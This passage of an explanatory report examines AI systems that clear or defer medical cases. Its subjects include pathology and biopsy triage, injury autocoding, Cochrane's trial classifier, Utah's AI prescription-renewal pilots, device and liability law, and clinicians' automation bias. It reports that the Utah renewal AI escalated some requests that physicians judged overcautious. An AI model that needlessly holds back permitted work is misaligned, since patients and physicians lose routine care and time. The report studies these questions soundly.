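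In the final phase, pathologists could consult the AI while reading. The share of cases that needed extra stains fell at all three hospitals, from 39% to 24% at the first. Reports there were ready about 30 hours sooner, but the changes in reporting time at the other two hospitals were not statistically significant. These are before-and-after comparisons, and faster reports don't necessarily mean that pathologists worked fewer hours. Some of the authors worked for Paige. *Practical implementation of AI in a non‐academic, non‐commercial Pathology laboratory* found that reporting times at a smaller laboratory rose at first, then fell by about nine hours, with around a third fewer extra stains.

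### Has any laboratory removed the pathologist?

None of these studies describes a laboratory that signs out tissue biopsies no pathologist has seen, though this doesn't prove that no laboratory does. FocalPoint, by contrast, has been approved for decades to file smears without a pathologist seeing them. Recent reviews also describe tools that work alongside pathologists. *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology* lists Galen Breast's functions as sorting cases, marking suspicious areas, ordering stains, grading and drafting reports. *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology*, from October 2026, concludes that the evidence on prostate biopsies mainly supports evaluating AI under supervision.

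Some hospitals use AI only to decide which biopsies pathologists read first. *Artificial intelligence-based triage of large bowel biopsies can improve workflow* (Mayall, Goodhead and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of this on a backlog at an NHS hospital. The AI caught 97.6% of cases with cancer or a precancerous growth.

The closest project to unattended reporting is COBIx, a British study of an AI for bowel biopsies. The University of Warwick says the study will compare the AI with pathologists' original diagnoses on about 10,000 biopsies from 12 NHS trusts, and aims to let the AI report normal biopsies in future. The protocol, University Hospitals Coventry and Warwickshire NHS Trust's *COBIx* (2025), was in its fifth version in October 2025. COBIx can estimate how often the AI would wrongly clear a biopsy, but errors in the original diagnoses would make that estimate less accurate.

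According to ISRCTN's *COBIx*, bowel biopsies make up about 10% of tissue requests, and 30% to 40% of those biopsies are normal. If the AI cleared 55% of the normal ones, as IGUANA did, pathologists would have only about 2% fewer cases to read across the whole laboratory.

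## Deferral outside image reading: records, research papers and prescriptions

Bowel biopsies are hard to audit because the original diagnosis may be wrong. Injury reports and research abstracts are easier to audit because a second person can read the same text the machine was given, and can often determine the right answer in a minute or two. Prescription renewals are also written records, but whether a renewal is safe can depend on facts about the patient that are not in the text.

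### Injury reports

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics collects short descriptions of about 300,000 injuries and illnesses at work each year. To count falls on wet floors, for example, the bureau first needs to give each description a set of numeric codes. Measure's *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* gives the example of a sanitation worker who slipped while mopping a gym and broke an arm. That report gets five codes, for the occupation, type of injury, part of the body, event and object that caused the harm. According to the bureau's *Note to Reviewer*, staff in state and regional offices coded these reports by hand. The bureau's machine coder learns from reports that people have already coded.

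A program like this can give each possible code a probability, which lets it defer one code at a time. For example, it might give a 99% probability that the injury was a fracture but only a 60% probability that the event was a slip. With a threshold of 90%, it would enter the first code and leave the second to a person. A mammography model, by contrast, usually has to clear or refer the whole exam.

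Errors also matter less here, because one wrong code barely changes a national statistic. A program that always confuses slips with trips would still distort it.

The bureau also planned to test how showing staff the machine's suggested codes affected their accuracy and speed. Suggestions may help a coder who is unsure, but they weaken later audits, because someone who has seen the machine's answer is no longer an independent check on it.

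### Research papers

Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, mostly looks for randomised trials, but its database searches also return thousands of other papers. Its classifier scores each paper's title and abstract and discards the papers least likely to be trials, and people screen the rest.

In *Machine learning reduced workload with minimal risk of missing studies* (2021), Thomas, McDonald and colleagues trained the classifier on one set of records and chose its threshold on another, aiming for 99% sensitivity. They then tested it on trials already in Cochrane reviews. Their earlier evaluation, *Automating RCT identification can identify more than 99% of RCTs*, found that the classifier kept more than 99% of such trials and could cut manual screening by 77%.

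Suppose a search returns 10,000 records, 300 of them trials. At those rates, people would read 2,300 records and miss three trials, or one for every 2,600 records left unread. The ratio was similar in AITIC, where the AI saved about 3,600 reads for each cancer it missed. But a missed trial usually changes a review's result only slightly, and the reviewers may still find it in another paper's reference list.

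The 99% is an average, and the classifier was more likely to miss older records, so a review of a decades-old drug could miss more than 1% of its trials. The test also has a form of verification bias, because it contains only trials that people had already found.

Auditing a random sample of the discarded records would take little work but would not be very informative. If reviewers read a tenth of the 7,700 discards in the example, they would have about a one in four chance of finding at least one of the three lost trials. Cochrane's main advantage over a screening service is its archive of known trials, on which it can test a new version of the classifier without waiting years for outcomes.

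### How Utah's renewals work

In January 2026, Utah began letting an AI system from the company Doctronic handle prescription renewals. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, the state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules for 12 months, with one possible extension.

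A patient proves their identity online and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records. A chatbot then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If the AI judges a renewal appropriate, it can approve 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. It cannot start a new drug or change a dose.

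Otherwise it escalates the case, which is Doctronic's term for deferring to a physician. It must escalate if the pharmacy records show a newer prescription with a different dose, if the patient's answers conflict, or if the case is complex or falls outside clinical guidelines. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician at any point. The agreement refers to "predetermined safety thresholds" for complexity but gives no figures, so outsiders can't check the thresholds the way they can with a mammography score.

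The list of permitted drugs determines some deferrals in advance. It has about 190 entries and leaves out controlled substances and injections. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) also described it as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This seems inconsistent with the list attached to the agreement, which includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the same memorandum describes kidney tests as relevant.

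### Withdrawing the physician in stages

Utah has since approved similar pilots. One, by the company Legion, covers renewals of psychiatric drugs. Another, by Nolla Health and described in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), lets an AI issue first prescriptions for topical acne treatments. In all three pilots, physicians first approve every prescription, then review prescriptions after the AI has issued them, and finally check a sample.

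| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Intensive review after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | 500 patients, reviewed daily |
| Later checks | 5–10% of renewals, monthly | Random sample, monthly | Sample, weekly |
| Required agreement with physicians | No figure in the agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | No figure reported |

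The second stage removes more protection than the table might suggest, because physicians can no longer stop a mistaken renewal before it takes effect. By the time they review it, the patient may have been taking the wrong drug for days. The signed agreement requires physicians to review every renewal in Doctronic's second phase, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says they will review a 10% sample. If that is now the plan, physicians would check about a tenth as many renewals just as the AI began working alone.

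Legion's pass marks are a clear improvement, though they are based on few cases. To exceed 98% on 250 requests, Legion can have at most four disagreements, and a system with four could still have a true disagreement rate of about 4%. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Legion's AI must also escalate immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, signs of mania or pregnancy.

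### Five months of results

Doctronic's pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's results for the first five months. The table converts the percentages to counts per 1,000 requests.

| Per 1,000 requests | AI recommends renewal | AI escalates |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 720 | 280 |
| Physician agrees | 655 | 193 |
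| Physician disagrees | 65 | 87 |

In the 65 disagreements about renewal, the physician wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result. In the other 87, the physician thought the AI had been too cautious.

An agreement rate of 91% on renewals would fail Legion's test by a wide margin. The state also gives a higher figure, 97%, which is the share of recommended renewals that either the first physician or a second one found appropriate. But second physicians reviewed only the cases the first had questioned, so their review could raise the figure but not lower it. If second physicians had also reviewed the 655 approvals, they would probably have questioned some of them.

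The second reviews show how much physicians differ, since they approved about two-thirds of the renewals that the first physician had questioned. Utah state officials reported in *Healthcare AI*, their slides for the medical board, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That is a reasonable standard for a subjective decision but a weak one for safety, because two physicians who see the same incomplete history can agree and both be wrong.

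The physicians who produced these figures work for Doctronic, and Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small. The state has started an independent review.

The AI has not reduced physicians' work so far, because a physician still reviews every request. In the final phase, physicians would handle the 280 escalated requests and audit 36 to 72 of the 720 renewals, so reviews would fall by about two-thirds, similar to the drop in reads in AITIC. Physicians would save a smaller share of their time, because the AI handles the easy cases. Doctronic argued in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient.

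### What an audit can find

Disputed renewals are common enough for an audit to track. About 3% of the renewals the AI recommended satisfied neither physician. Auditors would need to review about 750 renewals before the change and 750 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 6%. By comparison, a breast screening service needs about 73,000 screens before a change and 73,000 after it to detect a three-point fall in sensitivity.

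Serious harm is much rarer and harder to count. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. In its own analyses, Doctronic rated the disagreements between its AI and physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. But a physician had authorised all of those renewals, so these findings are weak evidence of how safe the AI would be on its own. Even if none of the 1,000 patients in the second phase came to serious harm, the true rate could be as high as one in 330.

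In the final phase, physicians will still see every escalated case, so they will notice when the AI is too cautious, but they will see at most a tenth of the cases it wrongly renews. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. Removing only the 87 overcautious escalations would cut the share going to physicians from 28% to 19%, but a looser rule would probably also renew some of the 193 requests that physicians agreed needed a closer look.

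Escalated patients go to doctors in Doctronic's own telehealth service, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The company therefore runs the AI, treats the patients it defers and employs the people who grade it, whereas the AI vendor in a national screening programme doesn't employ the readers. Doctronic's overlapping roles make the independent review more important, and the state would do well to continue it into the final phase, when no physician will see most renewals.

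### Objections to the pilot

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot after it had begun, and in April asked the state to suspend it immediately. The board argued that every refill is a chance to adjust the dose, check for side effects and ask whether the drug still works, and that patients who miss these checks may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) declined because a physician was still reviewing every decision, which answers the board's objection only for the first phase.

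The board's concern is strongest where the AI lacks information. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed but, as the state acknowledges in its May memorandum, does not reliably show laboratory results, blood pressure, a new diagnosis, a pregnancy or a doctor's decision to stop a drug. A patient may not mention these to a chatbot, or may not know that they matter.

The state replied that other ways of getting a refill have the same gap. A Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency refill from dispensing records, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, and telehealth doctors often renew drugs for patients whose records they can't see. But the memorandum concedes that pharmacists and emergency doctors see the patient in person, and that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which Doctronic's renewals are mainly for.

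Requiring full medical records would shut out many of the people the pilot is meant to help, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. The state therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment, and note the reason if they refuse. Patients who refuse both can still get a renewal. This may well be safer for a patient who would otherwise run out of blood pressure tablets, but the state said in its three-month update that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

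The agreement figures can't settle this dispute, because the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. Referring a case helps only if the clinician can do better than the AI, and a physician who reads only the chatbot's notes is unlikely to. Auditors would learn more by comparing a sample of renewals with the patients' full medical records, or by contacting the patients some weeks later.

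In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) told the board that agreement rates alone do not establish safety. It also warned of automation bias, which may have inflated the 91%, and opposed any move to unsupervised renewals without independent evidence. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, rejected the idea that renewal is a low-risk administrative task.

Some of the state's proposals address these objections well. The state wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, from the list. Before each refill of three drugs that prevent blood clots, the AI would ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, new painkillers and planned procedures, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. Patients on these drugs would also need current laboratory results on file and a physician visit after about 90 days. Rules like these are easier to audit than an AI's judgement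 of complexity, because an inspector can search the logs for a patient who answered "yes" and got an automatic refill.

The pilots' scope is already widening. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs once it has shown that the system is safe. According to TechTarget, Stanford health policy researcher Michelle Mello warns that vendors may make large changes to an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it first received. Nolla Health's AI chooses a treatment instead of continuing one that a clinician chose, although it can pick only from preapproved options and doesn't treat severe acne. The company says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations. Skin creams are a sensible place to start because a poorly chosen one will usually do less harm than a wrongly renewed blood thinner.

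## Approval, professional rules and liability when AI clears a case

Utah agreed not to enforce some of its licensing rules against Doctronic. A screening service that wants AI to clear exams rarely gets such a waiver, so it must establish whether the company may sell the software for this use, whether the service may leave the exams unread, and who pays if the software misses a cancer. Permission to sell the software for this use doesn't settle whether the service may leave exams unread. ChestLink is certified in Europe to report normal chest X-rays on its own, but its maker says legal reasons kept a Dutch hospital from using it that way.

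### Permission to sell in Europe

European law sorts medical devices into four risk classes: low (I), low to medium (IIa), medium to high (IIb) and high (III) (European Commission, 2025). Rule 11 of the device regulation puts software that informs a diagnosis in at least class IIa. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm someone's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Software in class IIa or above needs a certificate from an independent assessor before it goes on sale.

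Whether a hospital may let the software act alone depends on its intended purpose, which the maker defines and the certificate covers, rather than on its risk class. The mammography software that Blum and colleagues tested in Switzerland has a European certificate, but its intended purpose is to work alongside a human reader. They simulated using it alone and wrote that recalling women in practice without involving radiologists would be neither ethical nor legal.

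Rule 11 may change. In December 2025 the Commission published a *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* to simplify device law. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) reports that one aim is to keep software out of the higher classes when it has little effect on patients. That should make little difference to software that clears cancer screening exams, because a mistake there can be fatal. The European Parliament's health committee has largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The current rule applies until the reform becomes law.

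### What the AI Act means by human oversight

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need an independent assessment. Article 14 of the Act requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, stay alert to automation bias, stop the system, and "disregard, override or reverse the output" in any particular situation.

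The article requires human oversight in proportion to the system's risks and autonomy. It doesn't require a person to check every result, so it isn't a ban on clearing exams without a clinician. In the same article, the legislators chose to require a human check of each decision for remote biometric identification but not for medical devices. Nobody may act on a biometric match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

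A service that lets AI clear exams would still need human oversight. Someone has to monitor how many exams the AI clears, because being able to switch it off does little good if nobody notices that it is clearing too many. Staff also need to be able to pull back a cleared exam if, for example, the woman reports a lump.

These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved the start date for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. A summary by the law firm White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, confirms that this date covers medical devices. The delay was partly due to late technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published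 only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

Products already on the market by August 2028 have to comply only once their design changes significantly. This gives makers a reason to leave old products unchanged, although Larsen and colleagues' comparison of two versions of Transpara suggests that services may gain from updates. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, so whether that deadline covers older products in public hospitals may depend on whether those hospitals count as public authorities.

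The duties could also shrink before they take effect. The European Parliament and Council let the Commission limit requirements of the AI Act where device law already gives equal protection. The industry body MedTech Europe reports that Parliament wanted to move the AI rules for devices into device law, but the Council, which represents national governments, kept both sets in force. The December 2025 proposal reopens the question because it would also amend the AI Act's list of product laws. TÜV-Verband, which represents German inspection bodies, warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could put patients at risk, though its members have a financial interest in such checks. A hospital planning to clear exams in 2028 would be unwise to treat any of these dates as final.

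### The American approach

The FDA also ties each authorisation to an intended use. Makers of software that assists a reader can show that clinicians do better with it than without it. Makers of software that acts alone have to show that the software itself is accurate, as IDx-DR's maker did by beating minimum accuracy figures set in advance. American law, too, has no single risk class for devices that decide alone. The FDA put IDx-DR in class II, the middle of its three classes, with special conditions, while AutoPap went through premarket approval, the most demanding route.

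Image-reading software would remain under FDA control even if a doctor signed off on its results. Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016, but not software that analyses medical images.

The table shows what some of the products discussed so far may do. Authorisation in one place doesn't carry over to another.

| Product and use | What its authorisation or guidance allows | Cases a person still reviews |
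|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, retinal photographs, US | Gives a result alone | Positive results and ungradable images |
| FocalPoint, smear slides, US | Files up to 25% of slides alone | All other slides |
| ChestLink, chest X-rays, EU | Reports high-confidence normal films alone | All other films |
| DERM, skin lesions, England | Discharges patients alone | All other patients, and anyone with black or brown skin |
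| ProFound, mammograms, Europe | Assists a reader | Every exam |
| Radiology triage software, US | Reorders the worklist | Every image |

### Permission to leave an exam unread

ChestLink is the only one of the four unaided products that reads X-rays. The others use photographs or slides, which expose nobody to radiation. Radiation law is probably part of the reason only one product reads X-rays, because it gives people duties that software can't hold.

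The EU's 2013 radiation safety directive (2013/59/Euratom) requires that every medical exposure take place "under the clinical responsibility of a practitioner". A practitioner is a doctor, dentist or other health professional, and the responsibility includes clinical evaluation of the outcome. The directive doesn't explicitly require the practitioner to look at the image in person. A clinic could argue that a radiologist who approves the AI's use and answers for its results meets the requirement. Whether that argument succeeds depends on national law and regulators, so the same European certificate can lead to different practice in Lithuania and the Netherlands.

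In Great Britain, the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 require employers to ensure that staff record "a clinical evaluation of the outcome of each exposure". These staff need training and the employer's authorisation, but they don't have to be radiologists, which is why radiographers can read mammograms. However, the regulations give this task to people, so a hospital that filed an AI's result as the whole evaluation would be taking a considerable legal risk, even if the AI became more accurate. Amending the regulations could remove that risk, and official guidance accepting the practice would at least reduce it.

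The NHS breast screening programme in England also requires double reading by humans, as Kelly and colleagues point out, so national guidelines would have to change before AI could replace the second reader. The computer system would need changes too. At the time of their study, it couldn't automatically record the AI's results, and it required a reason for each recall, which the AI doesn't give.

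If AI replaces one reader, the other still evaluates the exam, so the NHS could permit this by changing its own programme rules. EDITH is testing that design as research. Clearing exams with no human reader would also raise a problem under the radiation regulations. DenseBreast-info's *Mammography AI Screening Tools, Comparative Tables* says that AI "can replace a second radiologist reader" in countries that require two. There is some evidence that AI is accurate enough to do this, but the rules in England do not yet allow a screening service to make the replacement.

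American rules require at least one physician to interpret every mammogram. FDA regulations set that physician's qualifications, and each report must include "the name of the interpreting physician who interpreted the mammogram". An American clinic can give the physician AI support, but it couldn't let software clear two-thirds of exams, as in AITIC. These regulations cover only mammography. For a chest X-ray, the obstacles would be the software's authorisation, state licensing law and insurers' payment rules.

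The rules for smear slides allow much more automation. Federal laboratory regulations limit a person to 100 slides in 24 hours and require a senior specialist to confirm abnormal results. For automated screening devices, the laboratory "must follow manufacturer's instructions" and meet the other applicable requirements. The FDA approved instructions under which AutoPap files a quarter of slides, so a laboratory can leave those slides unread. The United States therefore lets a machine clear a test for cervical cancer but not one for breast cancer. The amount of evidence can't explain this difference, since MASAI alone included far more women than AutoPap's submission had slides.

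### One missed cancer and three possible defendants

Suppose a 60-year-old woman in an EU country has a mammogram in early 2027. The AI clears it and no clinician looks at it. Twenty months later she finds a lump, and the cancer has spread to her lymph nodes. Experts review the mammogram and see a small tumour.

Her claim against the maker would come under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 if the maker put that software on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write the directive into national law. The new directive counts software as a product. Products put on the market earlier stay under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software, and lawyers have disagreed about whether it covers software.

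She would have to prove that the software was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Proving a defect is the hardest step for her, because every screening test misses some cancers. If the maker had promised that the software would catch 98% of cancers, and it did, the maker would argue that hers was among the 2% it was expected to miss. She could reply that, under the directive, courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so, but it is unclear whether they will apply that to a diagnostic test.

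Her case would be much stronger if something had gone wrong with the software as a whole. In Aberdeen, an upgrade to the X-ray machines tripled the share of women the AI flagged. If an upgrade had instead pushed scores down and the maker had known, her lawyers could point to a fault affecting thousands of exams. Once her claim is plausible, the directive also lets a court order the maker to disclose relevant records, and if the maker refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she has shown that the defect or link is likely.

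She would generally have to prove that the hospital was at fault, for example by showing that it used software outside its intended purpose, set the threshold badly or ignored an alarm. If the hospital did none of these things, she may have no claim against it. She might have won had a person made the same mistake, but a court can't judge whether software was careless in the same way. In the English case Penney v East Kent Health Authority, for example, women developed cervical cancer after screeners had passed their smears as normal. The health authority argued that screening inevitably misses some disease, but the Court of Appeal upheld the finding of negligence, because a screener should pass a slide only when confident that it is normal.

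A health service that pays a company to read its tests may still be liable for the company's errors. In Morrissey v Health Service Executive (2020), the Irish Supreme Court held the national health service liable for errors by private laboratories it had hired to read smears. People made those errors, though, and a court would have to decide whether to treat a software supplier like a laboratory.

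She must also show that the delay made her worse off, and many claims about late diagnosis fail on this point. In Gregg v Scott (2005), a doctor's error cut a man's estimated chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. He lost in the House of Lords because he would probably not have survived that long even with prompt treatment. Some other countries do compensate for a lost chance.

No clinician read her mammogram, so she has no radiologist to sue for misreading it. Her lawyers could still consider a claim against the doctor who approved the clearing rule, or against a GP who dismissed her lump because of the normal result. A radiologist who had signed a batch of cleared exams without opening them would be an obvious target. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", where the nearest person takes the blame for a system they barely control.

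If both the maker and the hospital were at fault, the directive lets her recover the full amount from the maker, which can then claim against the hospital. She generally has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the harm, the defect and who was responsible. Her right also expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear, which may matter for a cancer that appears several screening rounds later.

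The directive doesn't apply in Great Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still follows the older European rules. In the United States, a device's route to approval affects who can be sued. The Supreme Court held in Riegel v Medtronic (2008) that premarket approval blocks many state-law claims against a device's maker. FocalPoint's maker may therefore have protection that makers of devices authorised by less demanding routes mostly lack.

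### Makers who accept the risk

In 2019 the American Medical Association adopted a policy that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for its failures and carry insurance. The company behind IDx-DR has said it does so. A clinic with no eye specialist almost needs this arrangement, because its staff can't judge whether the software read a retina correctly.

Even when IDx-DR works as expected, about one in eight people with the disease get a negative result, and such a promise might pay none of them if it covers only "malfunctions". A clinic should also check whether the promise still applies if it changes its camera, sets a local threshold or installs a software update late. In the EU, a contract between maker and hospital can't remove the patient's own rights under the directive.

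Compensation can easily outweigh the money saved on reading. The hypothetical service described earlier saves 120,000 reads, or about 830 hours at 25 seconds each, but misses about 13 cancers that double reading would have caught. Ahsen and colleagues put the average cost of a missed cancer at $756,156 or more. One such payment would cancel the saving unless an hour of a reader's time cost over $900. This comparison is rough because it combines American compensation with British reading speeds and leaves out the false recalls avoided. It still suggests that a service clearing exams purely to save money should settle who would pay compensation before it starts. If a service can't hire enough readers, the hours saved may be worth more to it than the wages.

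### What mock jurors think of radiologists who disagree with AI

Liability also affects how clinicians treat the cases they do read. In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues had American adults read about a radiologist who was sued after missing a brain bleed. With no AI in the story, 56% sided with the patient. That share was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 73% when the AI had flagged it and the radiologist had disagreed. Software that agreed with the radiologist therefore gave little or no protection. A version about lung cancer showed the same pattern with a smaller gap.

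Telling participants how often the AI's flags were wrong lowered the 73% to about 49%, which gives hospitals a reason to keep local records of false alarms. In Warren and colleagues' study, panels dismissed the AI's correct flags for 93 women and correctly dismissed 2,307 false alarms. The 93 cases would look very bad in court if presented alone, but a jury that heard both numbers might see the panels' decisions differently.

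An earlier experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had about 2,000 American adults judge a doctor who had received treatment advice from AI. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. Rejecting unusual advice did not protect doctors in a similar way. Participants in both experiments read short written cases, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and deliberate together. In England and the rest of Europe, judges rather than juries decide most negligence claims.

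Still, radiologists have a clear incentive to accept AI flags. A radiologist who dismisses a flag leaves a record that a lawyer can find, while one who recalls a healthy woman is unlikely to be sued. If radiologists respond by accepting more flags, recalls will rise. Schiaffino and colleagues advise that radiologists may overrule breast AI without explaining why in the report. This saves time and protects their independence, but a short note (such as "unchanged since 2024") would leave the radiologist in a better position after a missed cancer.

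None of these experiments tested a case in which AI cleared an exam and no doctor read it. Jurors might blame the hospital for not having a doctor look, or they might accept a system that had performed well in clinical trials. Until someone tests this, the results are a poor guide to the liability that comes with letting AI clear exams.

### Should the law require a human signature?

The best argument for requiring a clinician's signature is that it gives the patient somebody to hold responsible. A clinician has a licence to lose, a duty to the patient and usually insurance, and courts have long experience of judging clinicians' mistakes. The woman in the example might have to argue about software defects for years, whereas a radiologist's failure to report a visible tumour is a familiar claim. The rule is also easy for an inspector to enforce, and it keeps readers employed in case the AI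 has to be withdrawn.

The argument against requiring a clinician's signature is that it protects patients only if the clinician reads the exam properly, and then the service saves no reads. If the clinician signs without looking, the patient has someone to sue but no added protection from a missed cancer. Even a real check may find little, as happened in MAVARIC with the slides that FocalPoint would have filed. The check on DERM's discharges was more worthwhile, so requiring the same check wherever AI clears cases would waste effort in some services and save lives in others.

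A more sensible requirement would make a named clinician responsible for the clearing rule instead of for each cleared exam. That person would approve the threshold, see the audit results and have the power to stop the system, which is close to what Article 14 requires. The maker would carry insurance for misses, on terms the hospital could read in advance. This arrangement wouldn't satisfy current British radiation law, and it would still leave some patients without compensation unless the insurance covered misses that were nobody's fault. Health services could use the savings to set up a no-fault fund for those patients but, judging by the figures above, savings on reading alone might not cover it.

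## How well clinicians check AI, and what that implies for overseeing advanced AI

Even a clinician who looks at every case may not notice when the AI is wrong. Researchers have tested this by deliberately giving clinicians wrong suggestions.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong. The table gives the results as *Augmentation or erosion* reports them.

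| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the second group wrong. The gap probably overstates the harm, because correct suggestions may have raised the figures in the first column. Suggestions after the first ten were also wrong 30% of the time, and radiologists using such a poor product at work would soon distrust it. A product that is almost always right could be more dangerous in this respect, because its users would have little reason to look for mistakes.

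False alarms can mislead readers too. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a test in which nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" 63% of the time without AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time either way. Each figure comes from only 30 readings.

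Readers can also trust AI too little, as the London arbitration panels did when they overruled correct flags. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, warns of both too much trust and too little. Readers' recent experience with the AI may partly explain the difference. Dratsch's radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, whereas most of the flags the London panels reviewed were false alarms.

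A radiologist can also abandon a correct first impression. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a radiologist notices faint spikes around a lump, sees that the AI scored it low, and reports it as benign. The Aberdeen service avoided this by releasing the AI's result only after the readers had decided.

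### When almost every case is normal

People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of an American screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer, they missed 12%. The radiologists may have seen the abnormalities equally well both times but been less willing to call them cancer when cancer was rare.

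Laboratory studies can therefore make readers look more alert than they are at work. For example, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used a set of mammograms in which half the women had cancer, about 60 times the usual share in screening.

A deferral system changes how common cancer is among the exams each reader sees. In the hypothetical service described earlier, the AI clears 60,000 of 100,000 exams, and these contain 16 of the 800 cancers. The exams it refers contain about 20 cancers per 1,000, compared with 8 per 1,000 among all exams, which may help the readers stay alert. But someone auditing the cleared exams would encounter only one cancer in every 3,750. Such rarity may partly explain why the Manchester screeners missed all four cases of CIN3 or worse when they quickly rechecked the slides FocalPoint would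 have filed.

A screening service could plant exams with known cancers among the ones its auditors read, much as airports show security staff fake images of weapons in luggage. This would make cancers less rare in the audit and let the service measure how many its auditors miss.

### Do doctors lose their skill?

If a service has to withdraw its AI, its clinicians need to be able to do the work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) raised doubts about whether they can. They studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, and looked only at colonoscopies done without the AI. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage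 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). This was a before-and-after comparison, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall.

A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

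| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse in the last phase than in the first. The less experienced doctors found more growths while using AI but did not clearly keep the gain. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

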